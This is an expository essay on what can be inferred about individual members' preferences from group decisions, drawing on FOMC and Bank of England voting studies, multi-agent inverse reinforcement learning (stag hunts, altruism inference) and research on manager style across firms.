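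### Why the chair's proposals pass

FOMC transcripts show that the committee adopts the policy its chair proposes. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, argue that the proposals pass because the chair designs them to pass. If so, US interest rates don't necessarily reveal what the chair wants.

In their later model, the chair makes the first proposal, and any change needs both her approval and a majority. If the committee rejects her proposal, the median member can make a counterproposal with probability γ. If γ is zero, she is the agenda-setting chair from the table. For a range of intermediate values, she anticipates the counterproposal and adjusts her first proposal just enough to produce the results in the consensus column, so the median member never has to make one.

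Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted the model to 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008, leaving out three years in which the Federal Reserve didn't target interest rates. They compared it with a model in which a dictator changes the rate only if it is more than a quarter of a percentage point from the one she wants. The dictator model predicted that the rate would stay the same at fewer than 7% of meetings, but it did so at about 53%. It also predicted that close to 60% of decisions would reverse the previous one, but only 3% did. The model with intermediate γ did much better on both counts. It also fitted better for each of the five chairs separately, although one of them, William Miller, had only 15 meetings.

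The 2010 and 2020 studies agree on the pattern in the rates but explain it differently. The 2010 study assumed that members had equal power and needed a supermajority. The 2020 study derived the pattern from a chair with special powers and a majority that could resist her. In the example, whose wishes the observer would be estimating depends on the model. The limits of 4% and 5% belong to two members of the supermajority in the 2010 model, and to the median member and the chair in the 2020 model.

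Even an observer who knew the second model was right couldn't tell which limit was the chair's. A chair who wants 5% and a median member who wants 4% would produce the same rates if they swapped preferences and γ were adjusted to match. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia therefore could not tell whether any of the five chairs favored higher or lower rates than the median member.

Transcripts seem to show a more powerful chair. For *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) hand-coded each participant's preferred policy, and the reasons for it, from the FOMC's discussions between 1966 and 1990. In an essay on this research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), they report that the chair's stated preference passed almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. But Riboni and Ruge-Murcia think a chair's stated preference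 already takes into account what the committee will accept. If so, a chair who compromised before the meeting would look the same in the transcript as one who always got the policy she wanted.

Howes and colleagues also found that members had less influence on later decisions after they dissented, even after accounting for the substance of their arguments. This gives members a reason to keep their disagreements out of the vote.

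### The same goals with different evidence

Howes and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different beliefs about how the economy works. Some participants thought higher interest rates mainly reduced inflation, while others thought they mainly destroyed jobs. Two people who care equally about prices and employment could therefore want different rates.

A committee can have regular dissents even when all its members want the same thing. In Gerlach-Kristen (2008), *The Role of the Chairman in Setting Monetary Policy*, every member wants to set the best possible interest rate but can only estimate it. In one type of committee, members support the chair's proposal if it is close enough to their own estimate. In the paper's example, the chair thinks the best rate is 1.70%, while members J and K think it is 2.15% and 2.30%. J and K will each accept a proposal within 0.20 percentage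 points of their own estimate, and the committee changes the rate in quarter-point steps.

With these numbers, the chair can propose 2.00% and win two to one, with K dissenting. For a unanimous vote, she has to propose 2.25%, and the record will show her supporting a rate more than half a point above her own estimate. Neither vote would reflect any difference in values.

Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, tried to separate preferences from information at the Bank of England. The Bank's nine-member committee publishes each member's vote, and 64% of the 142 meetings they studied had at least one dissent. In their model, members choose between a higher and a lower rate without knowing whether inflation is a threat. A member loses θ by wrongly choosing the lower rate and 1 − θ by wrongly choosing the higher one.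 The member should therefore vote for the higher rate if the probability that inflation is a threat is at least 1 − θ, a threshold that is lower for a hawk, who has a high θ, than for a dove.

Members also receive private signals, which may come from personal contacts or from reading the same data differently. Preferences and information affect votes differently. A hawk votes for the higher rate more often than a dove whether or not inflation is a threat. A well-informed member votes for it more often than a poorly informed one when inflation is a threat, and less often when it isn't. The researchers couldn't observe the threat directly, so they inferred its probability from the pattern of votes and from forecasts by market economists.

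If members voted sincerely, θ averaged 0.65 for the five internal members, who were executives of the bank, and 0.34 for the four external members. The average internal member would therefore vote for the higher rate if the threat was at least 35% likely, while the average external member would need it to be at least 66% likely. Internal members also had more precise information. In the most uncertain meetings, private assessments made a member up to 40 percentage points more likely to choose correctly.

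These figures describe groups because there were too few votes per person to estimate θ separately for each of the 27 people who served. A high θ also needn't mean that a member cares more about inflation. Hansen and colleagues point out that a member would vote the same way if they always started out expecting more inflation than the others, or if their economic model tended to recommend higher rates.

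### Voting against one's own evidence

The estimates also depend on whether members vote strategically. Suppose the foundation's committee can fund a clinic only by unanimous vote, and the clinic is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Ana, Ben and Chloe all want to fund it only if it is well run, and they think funding a badly run clinic is as bad as rejecting a well-run one. Each privately consults a different expert, who is right 70% of the time, and they vote without discussing what they heard.

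Ana's expert advises against the clinic. On that evidence alone, the chance that it is well run is 30%, so she should vote no. But her vote matters only if Ben and Chloe both vote yes. If they vote as their experts advise, that happens only when both experts approve of the clinic. Two favorable reports and one unfavorable one make the odds that it is well run

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

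or a 70% chance. Ana should therefore vote yes, against her own evidence. If Ben and Chloe reason the same way, their yes votes become less informative and the argument weakens. In the symmetric equilibrium, a member with an unfavorable report votes yes about 31% of the time.

Under majority rule, Ana's vote would matter only if Ben and Chloe disagreed. Their reports would then cancel out, so she should follow her own. An observer may therefore need to know the decision rule to interpret even signed votes. Someone who took Ana's yes at face value might conclude that her expert had approved of the clinic or that she was unusually fond of clinics.

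When Hansen and colleagues assumed that the Bank of England's members voted strategically, their estimates of θ were 0.54 for internal members and 0.51 for external ones. The difference fell from 0.30 to 0.02, although the votes were the same. The sincere model predicted new votes somewhat better, which is some reason to believe the larger gap. Gerlach-Kristen also quotes Janet Yellen, who served on the FOMC, as saying its members behave much less strategically than some models assume.

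Members can have other reasons to vote against their own judgment. Hansen and McMahon (2010), in *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, found signs that external members at the Bank of England exaggerated their expertise to win reappointment. These members may have voted against conventional wisdom partly to look well informed.

### What members say before they vote

Records of discussion can reveal disagreements that members keep out of their votes. In May 1998 Cathy Minehan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, told the FOMC that she was worried about inflation and argued for tighter policy, but then voted to leave the rate unchanged. In a 2016 transcript quoted by *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024), Daniel Tarullo explained that he had avoided dissenting because it was "institutionally important for us to project an ability to agree".

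Tsang and Yang trained a language model to find such cases. It compares a member's statements with the chair's and estimates the probability that the member voted no. They call this estimate "hidden dissent", regardless of how the member actually voted. Jordan scored 0.82 in 1992 and 0.80 in 1994. The score measures how strongly members disagreed with the chair but not what they wanted instead, because the data had only 244 no votes, too few to train a model to predict that as well.

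The model predicted votes with 84.2% accuracy on transcripts it hadn't seen, but always predicting yes would be right for about 93% of real votes. Because accuracy alone isn't convincing, Tsang and Yang also compared each meeting's average score with the forecasts that participants submit anonymously. Disagreement about the appropriate interest rate explained more than 12% of the variation in hidden dissent, while disagreement about the economic outlook explained almost none on its own. This suggests that the score reflects real differences over policy. But because the forecasts were anonymous, the comparison couldn't show whether the model had scored any particular member correctly.

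*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) tested the score by using it to predict economic growth. Ortiz and Rodrigo applied it to the FOMC's published minutes, which summarize the discussion and appear three weeks after a meeting. Adding hidden dissent to a forecast based on 123 economic series reduced the forecasting error by 4.1%. They had fixed this test in advance, so they couldn't have picked it for its result. However, scores from individual members' words in the transcripts did not improve the forecast. There is therefore better evidence that hidden dissent is informative about the committee than that it is informative about each member.

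A more direct check is to have people read what a member said and label the position it expresses. *Op-Fed* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) did this for 1,044 sentences from FOMC transcripts. The best language model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the speaker's stance on monetary policy correctly 61% of the time, compared with 89% for people. Stronger models have appeared since. The task is hard partly because speakers rarely state a position in a single sentence. To understand "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal", a reader has to go back 19 sentences to find that the proposal was to raise the rate by a quarter of a point.

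Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would reveal only what members chose to say. Ortiz and Rodrigo report that recorded disagreement halved after a 1993 reform that made the FOMC's deliberations more open to the public. Members who know that others will read the transcript may choose their words as carefully as their votes.

### Choosing a restaurant in Tokyo

Studies of central banks have no independent record of what each member privately wanted. In *Text-aided Group Decision-making Process Observation Method (x-GDP)*, Parady, Oyama and Chikaraishi (2023) collected such records from 217 groups of three to five friends, mostly students, whom they asked to choose a restaurant for a real dinner. The friends suggested places in a group chat, ranked them privately, and then discussed where to go.

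| Size of group | Chose nobody's favorite | Chose everybody's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0% |

We can calculate from the full results that the group's choice was a given member's favorite about 46% of the time in groups of three and 29% of the time in groups of five. The groups considered more than five restaurants on average, so the choice was still useful evidence about each member. But an observer who assumed that the choice was a given member's favorite would have been wrong more than half the time.

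The chat logs help explain whose wishes prevailed. In one group of five, a student whom Parady and colleagues call Mr. A argued early on for French food in Ginza, an expensive district, and posted a link to the menu. Mr. C said he preferred meat but added that "if everyone is in for French at Ginza, I don't mind". The group went to Ginza. The researchers think Mr. A got his way because he had a strong opinion and the others were willing to compromise. Someone who knew only where the group had dinner could not have told that Mr. A was enthusiastic about the choice and Mr. C was accommodating the others.

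Private rankings have limits too, because people can rank only the options somebody has suggested. In another group, all the suggestions were in Shinjuku, where the most senior of the three friends had a part-time job until seven that evening. His schedule may have determined the district before anyone ranked a restaurant. If so, the rankings wouldn't show whether the other two would have preferred another district.

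## What can be inferred when every member's actions are visible?

A recording of a rescue team or a warehouse full of robots can show what every member did at every moment. But members of a group act partly on what they expect from the others, so an action may reflect a member's expectations rather than their wishes.

Machine learning researchers usually describe such settings as Markov games. A Markov game has a set of situations, called states, and a set of possible actions for each member. At each step, all members act at once. The current state s and the members' joint action a determine how likely each next state is. Each member i also receives a reward r_i(s, a), which can depend on both. Each member tries to maximize its own total reward, with later rewards counting less.

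Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each control part of the foundation's budget and decide every month how much to spend. The state is the money left, and Ben's reward may depend on what Ana funds as well as what he funds. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function for each member from a joint trajectory, which is a record of the state and everyone's actions at each step.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) introduced the problem, using several agents that acted without coordinating. Its method, tested on traffic routing, learned a reward function for each agent, and a central controller then coordinated the agents by maximizing a weighted sum of those rewards. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) points out that each agent in this approach treats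 its teammates as part of the environment. That is risky with people who anticipate one another. If Ben holds money back in spring because he expects Ana to overspend, a method that ignores his expectations might label him thrifty.

Later methods mostly assume that the members' behavior forms some kind of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no member could do better by changing only her own behavior while the others kept theirs. This assumption alone rules out very little. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) notes that if every outcome is worth zero to everyone, any behavior is a Nash equilibrium. The paper therefore assumes a formula for the payoffs and estimates only its parameters, which a computer can do efficiently for a wide class of games. The accuracy of the inferred payoffs then depends on how well the formula fits the members' real ones.

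### Two hunters

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a stag hunt to show how much remains undetermined. Two hunters, Ana and Ben, each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare without knowing what the other will do. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently.

An observer sees both of them hunt stag every time. If this is a Nash equilibrium, Ana must do at least as well by hunting stag as she would by switching to hare while Ben kept to stag. The same must hold for Ben. The observer learns nothing else from their choices, so the true payoffs could be any of these (Ana's first):

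| What they do | Original game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ana stag, Ben hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Ana hare, Ben stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the original game, Ana hunts stag because she trusts Ben to do the same, and she would hunt hare if she expected him to. In the second game, she would hunt stag whatever he did. In the third, she would be just as happy to hunt hare while Ben went after the stag alone and ended up worse off. Ana's motives are different in each game, but her behavior so far is identical.

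The same thing happens in longer games. Suppose each member always takes the same action in a given state. Adapting Freihaut and Ramponi's result, we can write every reward function that fits as

r_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ E[V_i(s′)] − A_i(s, a)

V_i(s) is the total reward that member i expects from state s onward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms contain the ambiguity that already exists when one person makes decisions over time. A_i is a penalty. It must be zero for the joint action the members took, and it can't be negative if only member i departs from that action. If anybody else departs from it, A_i can be any number.

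Three members with ten actions each have 1,000 possible joint actions in every state. Equilibrium restricts Ana's penalty for only ten of them: the one the group took and the nine in which only she acts differently. But when she decides by herself, the observer can compare the option she chose with every option she had.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a reward function to fit all the equilibria of the true game. This would narrow the set of possible reward functions, but an observer never sees the other equilibria if the hunters always hunt stag, and computing even one equilibrium can be intractable in a large game.

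### What occasional mistakes reveal

The observer learns more if the hunters sometimes choose the worse option. In an entropy-regularized game, each member receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the resulting equilibrium is a group version of Boltzmann rationality. Let q be the probability that Ben hunts stag. Let x be how much more Ana gets from stag than from hare if Ben hunts stag, and y how much more she gets if he hunts hare. Then

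ln(P(Ana hunts stag) / P(Ana hunts hare)) = β (q x + (1 − q) y)

In the original game, x is 3 and y is −1. Freihaut and Ramponi's example corresponds to β = 0.5 for Ana and β = 1 for Ben. Ana then hunts stag about 78% of the time and Ben about 89%. An observer who knows both values of β can calculate that stag is worth about 2.6 more than hare to Ana, averaged over what Ben does, and about 2.1 more to Ben, averaged over what Ana does.

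If the observer also assumes that x and y are the same for both hunters, she has two equations for two unknowns and can recover x = 3 and y = −1. Without that assumption, she has only one equation for Ana. Both x = 3, y = −1 and x = 2.6, y = 2.6 satisfy it, so she again cannot tell whether Ana would hunt stag alone.

Even the observer who assumes that the hunters are alike can't tell how Ana feels about Ben's choice. Suppose we add 10 to each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts hare, regardless of the hunter's own choice. Both would now be far better off if they both hunted hare (11 each instead of 3), but x and y are unchanged and so is their behavior. In a longer game, Ana might reveal that she wants Ben to hunt hare by steering him toward it, if her actions could influence his later choices.

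Freihaut and Ramponi also say that the randomness leaves only one equilibrium. That is true for these two hunters but not for every game. If both hunters had β = 5, the original payoffs would support two equilibria, one in which they nearly always hunted stag and one in which they nearly always hunted hare.

The equilibrium is unique in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff table describes both players. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out when an observer can recover that table. If one player has m actions and the other n, their choice frequencies provide m + n − 2 equations. With five actions each, there are 8 equations for 25 payoffs. The observer therefore has to assume that the payoffs depend only on a few known features, such as price and delivery time in a contest between two shipping firms.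 She can identify the weights on these features if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of all weights that fit.

They take β as known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops that assumption, which raises the familiar problem of separating β from the size of the payoffs. The paper fixes the overall size of the weights by assumption. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of β is wrong in proportion, but the relative importance of the features is still right. An observer could then say that a firm cares twice as much about price as about delivery time, but not how much it cares about either. However, these results are for zero-sum games, which colleagues are rarely in, and they don't carry over to games in which members' interests partly agree.

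### How much data it takes

Freihaut and Ramponi also calculate how many observations are enough to recover the set of rewards that fit, to a given accuracy. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of joint actions, meaning the possible combinations of one action from each member. With five actions each, three members have 125 joint actions and ten members have almost 10 million. Joint actions matter because the next state depends on what everybody does together. To know what Ana gave up by not spending more in March, the observer needs to know what would have happened next, which may differ for every combination of the others' decisions.

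When members act with some randomness, the bound for two players also depends on the probability of their rarest action. Halving that probability raises the bound sixteenfold. The observer has to see Ana hunt hare occasionally to judge how much worse she considers it.

These bounds describe how much data is sufficient for one simple procedure, so a better procedure might need less. But the procedure also relies on the observer being able to try any joint action in any state as often as she likes. That is feasible in a simulator, but she can't ask a real committee to spend its budget in every possible way.

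### What the methods assume

Practical methods return one reward function for each member rather than every one that fits the observed actions. The function returned depends on the method's assumptions about how members take account of each other.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that members take turns adjusting, each responding noisily to what the others are currently doing. Their method trains two kinds of model against each other. One imitates the recorded members, while the other learns to distinguish the recorded actions from the imitations. The second contains a candidate reward function for each member and improves by giving the recorded actions higher scores. In a simulated game in which one agent tried to keep another from a target, the estimated rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared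 with 0.45 for an earlier imitation method. However, the imitating models have to be trained in a simulator, and most human groups have no simulator available.

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that teammates know each other's goals. They start with a few profiles of possible teammates, such as one who cares only about the task and one who cares mostly about helping others. As the method works through the record of actions, it updates the probability each member would assign to the other fitting each profile. It then looks for the reward function that best explains each member's actions, given those changing beliefs.

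The method was tested on a simulated search and rescue team with a medic and an explorer. Both had to be present to evacuate a victim, so the medic often had to wait. The table compares the medic's true reward weights with those the method recovered when its profiles didn't include the explorer's true goals.

| What the medic is rewarded for | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.28 |
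| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Being near a victim | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Calling for help | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The recovered weights produced behavior much like the original, but they suggest a medic who likes waiting almost as much as saving people, when she waits because she can't evacuate anyone alone. Giving the method the explorer's true goals did not help, since it then estimated weights of 0.27 for waiting and 0.25 for evacuating. The method reproduced what the medic did without separating what she valued from what the job required of her. When Wu and colleagues gave it the opposite of each teammate's real goals, it did not converge.

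A third approach averages over what the others are likely to do. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) estimates how good each of a member's actions is on this average and infers the reward from those estimates. This avoids having to train an imitator against a judge. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to continuous movement and to recordings for which no simulator exists. It predicts which situations will follow from each action, averaged over the member's beliefs about the others, and estimates how much weight the member seems to put on the features of those situations.

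Zhang and colleagues look for a reward function compatible with the record, meaning one that makes the actions a member took more likely than the alternatives. They don't claim that it is the member's true reward function. In simulations with continuous movement, the correlation between estimated and true rewards ranged from 0.34 for one side of a competitive game to 0.83 in a cooperative one. The formulas separate beliefs from preferences, but they require some account of what members believe, and the researchers assume that members predict each other correctly. If Ben wrongly expects Ana to overspend, the method will still attribute his caution to his preferences.

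Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to receive a reward. In each pair, one mouse led and the other followed. The leader's estimated reward depended mainly on its location, and the follower's rose sharply when the two were close together. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the follower was motivated to stay near its partner. That may be right, but a follower that wanted only the food would also have reason to stay close, since it could not get any alone. The two motives are hard to tell apart because the method used only the positions of the mice and the distance between them.

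### When the payoffs come from someone else

So far, the observer has not known what members want. In a firm, the observer may also not know what management rewards. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) try to recover a hidden payoff mechanism, a rule that determines what each person receives based on everyone's actions. It might be a sales bonus that depends on how the rest of the team did. The mechanism is similar to an unknown aggregation rule, except that it turns actions into a payoff for each member instead of one joint outcome.

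An and Du use actions recorded while members are still learning how the scheme works. They assume each member keeps a score for every action. After each round, the member moves each score toward the payoff that action would have brought, given what the others did, and becomes more likely to choose actions with higher scores. An and Du start with a guess at the mechanism, calculate how members would learn under it, and adjust the guess until the predicted actions match the record.

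In the simplest version of An and Du's model, members respond directly to the others' actions. An and Du prove that observing everyone's actions in this case can reveal the difference between a member's payoffs from any two actions, for any given actions by the others. It can't reveal the part of the payoff that is the same whatever the member does. The observer here can separate x from y because she sees how Ana responds after Ben hunts stag and after he hunts hare, whereas the earlier observer of the two hunters learned only an average.

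In simulations with up to 300 agents, the method recovered the payoff differences well. But when An and Du gave it wrong settings for how the agents learned, it poorly predicted how they would behave under changed conditions. This is a serious limitation for studying an office, where people learn at different speeds and hear about the bonus from each other.

These payoffs may also reflect the institution's incentives rather than Ana's own values. If Ana makes more calls after a new bonus is introduced, the observer can estimate how strongly the scheme affects her choices. But a large bonus for someone who cares little about money could have the same effect as a small bonus for someone who cares a lot, so the observer would have to know the size of the bonus already to infer how much Ana cares about money.

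### When everyone has the same reward

Many of the simulated tests use teams whose members all receive the same reward. In one, two agents have to cover two landmarks, and Zhang and colleagues' method recovered nearly identical rewards for both. This was correct because the designers had given the agents the same goal. Yu and colleagues found that their method estimated highly correlated rewards for cooperating agents without prior information that they were cooperating.

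With people, the same result would say little about the individuals. Suppose Ana and Ben work on an ambulance crew that earns a team bonus for every patient who reaches the hospital in time. We can write each one's reward as

r_i(s, a) = k_i T(s, a) + v_i(s, a)

where T is the team's bonus, k_i is how much member i cares about it and v_i is everything else that matters to i. Ana would do the work for nothing because she wants the patients to live. Ben wants the money. As long as whatever saves patients also earns the bonus, both will drive equally fast and treat the same people first, and a learner that sees every action will correctly conclude that both act as if they wanted patients to arrive in time. It can't even tell who is more committed, because it can't separate k_i from β. To see a difference, the observer would need a case in which the bonus and the patient's interests conflict,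 such as a patient who would be better off with treatment at home.

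## What is learned by seeing the same person in different groups?

Ana and Ben's motives were hard to tell apart partly because they always worked on the same ambulance crew. An observer who also sees each of them with other colleagues can begin to separate what Ana brings to every group from what depends on Ben.

This can work even when the observer sees only joint outcomes. Say the foundation's members now work in pairs, and each pair spends a month awarding grants. Ana and Ben fund five clinics, Ben and Chloe seven, and Ana and Chloe six. If each member adds a fixed number of clinics to any pair they join, then

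A + B = 5

B + C = 7

A + C = 6

The three totals add up to 18 and count everyone twice, so A + B + C = 9. An observer who knows who was in each pair, but not how anyone voted, can subtract each pair's total from 9 to find the absent member's contribution: 2 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 4 for Chloe.

If Ana and Ben had always served together, she would know only that their contributions add up to 5. Ana's contribution could be 0 or 5, and observing the same pair for more months wouldn't narrow it down.

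Two groups are connected if they share a member or if a chain of shared members links them. Ben connects the first two pairs, so the observer can tell from them that Chloe adds two more clinics than Ana does, even if Ana and Chloe never work together. But connection isn't always enough to find each person's contribution. If Dev joins and the pairs are Ana and Ben, Ben and Chloe, Chloe and Dev, and Dev and Ana, the observer could credit Ana and Chloe with one more clinic each and Ben and Dev with one fewer each without changing any pair's total. A month in which Ana worked with Chloe, or in which anyone worked alone, would let her find all four contributions.

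The sums also assume that members don't affect each other's contributions. But one member's enthusiasm may increase another's, so that a pair's total is the product of their contributions instead of the sum. Contributions of about 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9 then fit the three pairs exactly. Adding and multiplying give the same answer about who is keenest on clinics, but if all three worked together, adding predicts 9 clinics and multiplying predicts about 14.5. If each pair also has its own effect on the total, there are six unknowns and only three totals, so Ana's contribution could be anything.

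In *Teams*, Bonhomme (2021) proposes methods for estimating individuals' contributions, whether additive or interacting, when researchers see only what teams produce. For interacting contributions, he assumes people fall into a limited number of types, which leaves far fewer combinations to estimate than if every pair were unique. He applies the methods to economists' research and inventors' patents.

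### Wanting something or wanting to help

Ana may fund clinics because she wants them or because Ben does. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these motives using records of everyone's actions. They write Ana's reward as

R_A = r_A + λ_A × (the average of the other members' r)

Here r_A is what Ana wants for herself, and λ_A is her altruism, the weight she puts on what the others want for themselves. At λ = 0 she ignores their interests, at λ = 1 their average interest matters as much to her as her own, and below zero she is willing to give something up to hurt them. Two people share a single goal if both have λ = 1 and have exactly opposed goals if both have λ = −1.

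A simplified example shows why one group isn't enough. Ana works in a kitchen with Ben, and making soup is worth c to her personally. Ben likes serving soup and gains 2 when she makes it. Her behavior suggests that making soup is worth 2 to her in all, so

c + 2λ = 2

She might enjoy cooking and not care about Ben (c = 2, λ = 0), or she might cook only for his sake (c = 0, λ = 1). The next day she works with Chloe, who wants the stove for herself and loses 1 when Ana uses it. Ana now behaves as if making soup were worth only 0.5, so

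c − λ = 0.5

The two equations together give λ = 0.5 and c = 1. Ana likes cooking, and she cares about her colleagues roughly half as much as she cares about herself. If Chloe had enjoyed serving soup as much as Ben does, the second day would have added no information.

The example assumes that the observer already knows what Ben and Chloe want. In practice she has to infer it from their behavior, which may also be partly altruistic. When decisions unfold over time, the ambiguity that exists within a single group is added to this, and it remains even if she knows how altruistic everyone is.

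Seeing Ana with new colleagues also helps with this problem. What happens after she acts depends partly on what her colleagues do, so from her point of view they are part of the environment. Changing them is like changing the foundation's budget rules, which helped narrow down one person's rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that regrouping can resolve both ambiguities. In their theorem, groups of n members are drawn from a pool of n + 1 people, and each person is observed in two groups. If each person's two groups differ enough, the data determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, because each leaves out only one person. With three people working in pairs, these are the three pairs in the grants example.

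"Enough" is defined by a condition on the rank of a matrix that records how each of Ana's actions changes the chances of what happens next in each group. The condition means that adding imaginary bonuses to Ana's rewards for reaching certain situations must change the behavior those rewards predict in at least one group, unless the bonus is the same in every situation. It fails if Ana's colleagues behave identically in both groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice.

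### Three chefs

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on simulated chefs who prepare tomato soup, two to a shift. One chef is rewarded for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and a third for both. The chefs can pass each other ingredients or block the pot. Their altruism is between −0.25 and 0, so they are selfish or slightly hostile.

The main method received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. Errors were scaled so that random guessing would have an error of 1.

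| Error in estimating | One pair | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| What each chef wants personally | 0.225 | 0.016 |
| How well a chef does with an AI partner built from the estimates | 0.330 | 0.025 |

Regrouping cut the first two errors by about nine tenths without additional recordings. But the altruism estimates are less precise than they look. If random guessing means picking any level from −5 to 5, the range the method allowed, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about a quarter of a point, which is as wide as the whole range of the chefs' altruism. The method could show that the chefs were close to selfish, but perhaps not which was the most hostile.

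For the last row, Villin and Dimitrakakis used the estimates in an AI partner that replaced one chef and whose altruism they could adjust. With estimates from all three pairs, it was almost as helpful as a partner that knew the true rewards. They also tested a partner based on an adapted version of Haynam and colleagues' method, which learned from one pair. When they made that partner more altruistic, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner helped with the wrong things.

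The benefit of regrouping depended on the method. In randomly generated games with three players, regrouping reduced the main method's altruism error from 0.352 to 0.024. The error of a slower method, which computes a full equilibrium for every candidate set of rewards, fell only from 0.059 to 0.040. Presumably its built-in assumptions about likely rewards made up for much of the information missing from one group's data. The slower method did less well in games with four players.

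These simulated players follow the model by design, but people may not. The model needs a record of each member's actions, so it wouldn't work with a list of grants alone. It also assumes that members know what the others want, because otherwise their behavior would change as they learned about each other. That assumption is reasonable for old friends, but regrouping often puts strangers together.

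The inference also requires that a person be equally altruistic toward everyone. If Ana is fond of Ben but not of Chloe, the kitchen example has two equations for three unknowns, and each new colleague adds another unknown. An observer who assumed a single λ would get a precise estimate that didn't describe Ana's altruism toward either colleague.

The model also assumes, less obviously, that all members are equally consistent, with the same β. Comparing one person's interests with another's requires this assumption. If Ana were twice as consistent as Ben, the formula would make her seem to care about him twice as much as she does.

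### Managers who change companies

Nobody can reshuffle a country's executives, but many of them change jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, used such moves to ask whether companies' policies vary with the people at the top. They followed slightly more than 500 top managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. For a policy y, such as the number of acquisitions a firm makes in a year, their model is roughly

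y = firm effect + year effect + current conditions + manager effects + error

The firm effect covers whatever stays constant about the company, and current conditions include its size and cash flow. A manager effect is the part of the policy that follows a person from firm to firm. Bertrand and Schoar couldn't separate it from the firm effect for anyone who stayed at one company throughout, for the same reason that an observer couldn't separate Ana's effect from Ben's if they always served together.

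Adding manager effects increased the share of variation that the model explained by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for acquisitions. Firms in the sample averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 25th percentile of estimated effects was associated with 0.49 fewer acquisitions a year than expected, and a manager at the 75th percentile with 0.44 more. Managers who favored acquisitions tended to spend less on research and on new plant and equipment.

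Managers' habits seemed to persist when they changed firms. If a firm had one percentage point more debt than expected under a manager, the manager's next firm had about half a point more than expected. Bertrand and Schoar checked whether the next firm had already been changing by repeating the test as if each manager had arrived three years earlier. The link almost disappeared, so the changes came after the manager arrived.

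But a board may decide on a change and then look for someone to carry it out. If a board wants to expand by buying competitors, it will probably hire a chief executive who has done that before, and the buying will start when she arrives. Her record would then be evidence of what two boards wanted. Bertrand and Schoar recognized that firms don't choose managers at random, and said they weren't estimating the effect a manager causes.

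*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examines changes of chief executive that boards had not planned. An earlier summary of the research, *Managers Who Lack Style* (posted by Small, 2011), describes data on 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. When a chief executive left because of death, ill health or, in some analyses, ordinary retirement, the firm's growth, investment, debt and profitability changed no more than usual. After other departures, Fee and colleagues found unusually large changes in policy, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They concluded that managers may have styles that affect firms, but that boards anticipate those styles when they hire.

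A chief executive who died may have mattered even if little changes under the successor, because a board that liked the old strategy can look for someone who will continue it. A more informative test would remove a chief executive for a while without letting the board choose a replacement. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) cites a study by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon that comes close to this by using chief executives' stays in hospital. That study found significant effects on investment and profitability. This is good evidence that chief executives matter to their firms, but not that they take the same style from one firm to the next.

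Schoar and colleagues also applied the original design to how strongly a firm's shares move with the market. Accounting for manager effects explained about seven percentage points more of the variation. The researchers found no sign that boards hired managers to suit the market conditions they expected, but couldn't rule out that matching between firms and managers explained part of the result. They warned that managers who change firms may have stronger styles than those who stay.

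### Shuffling the managers

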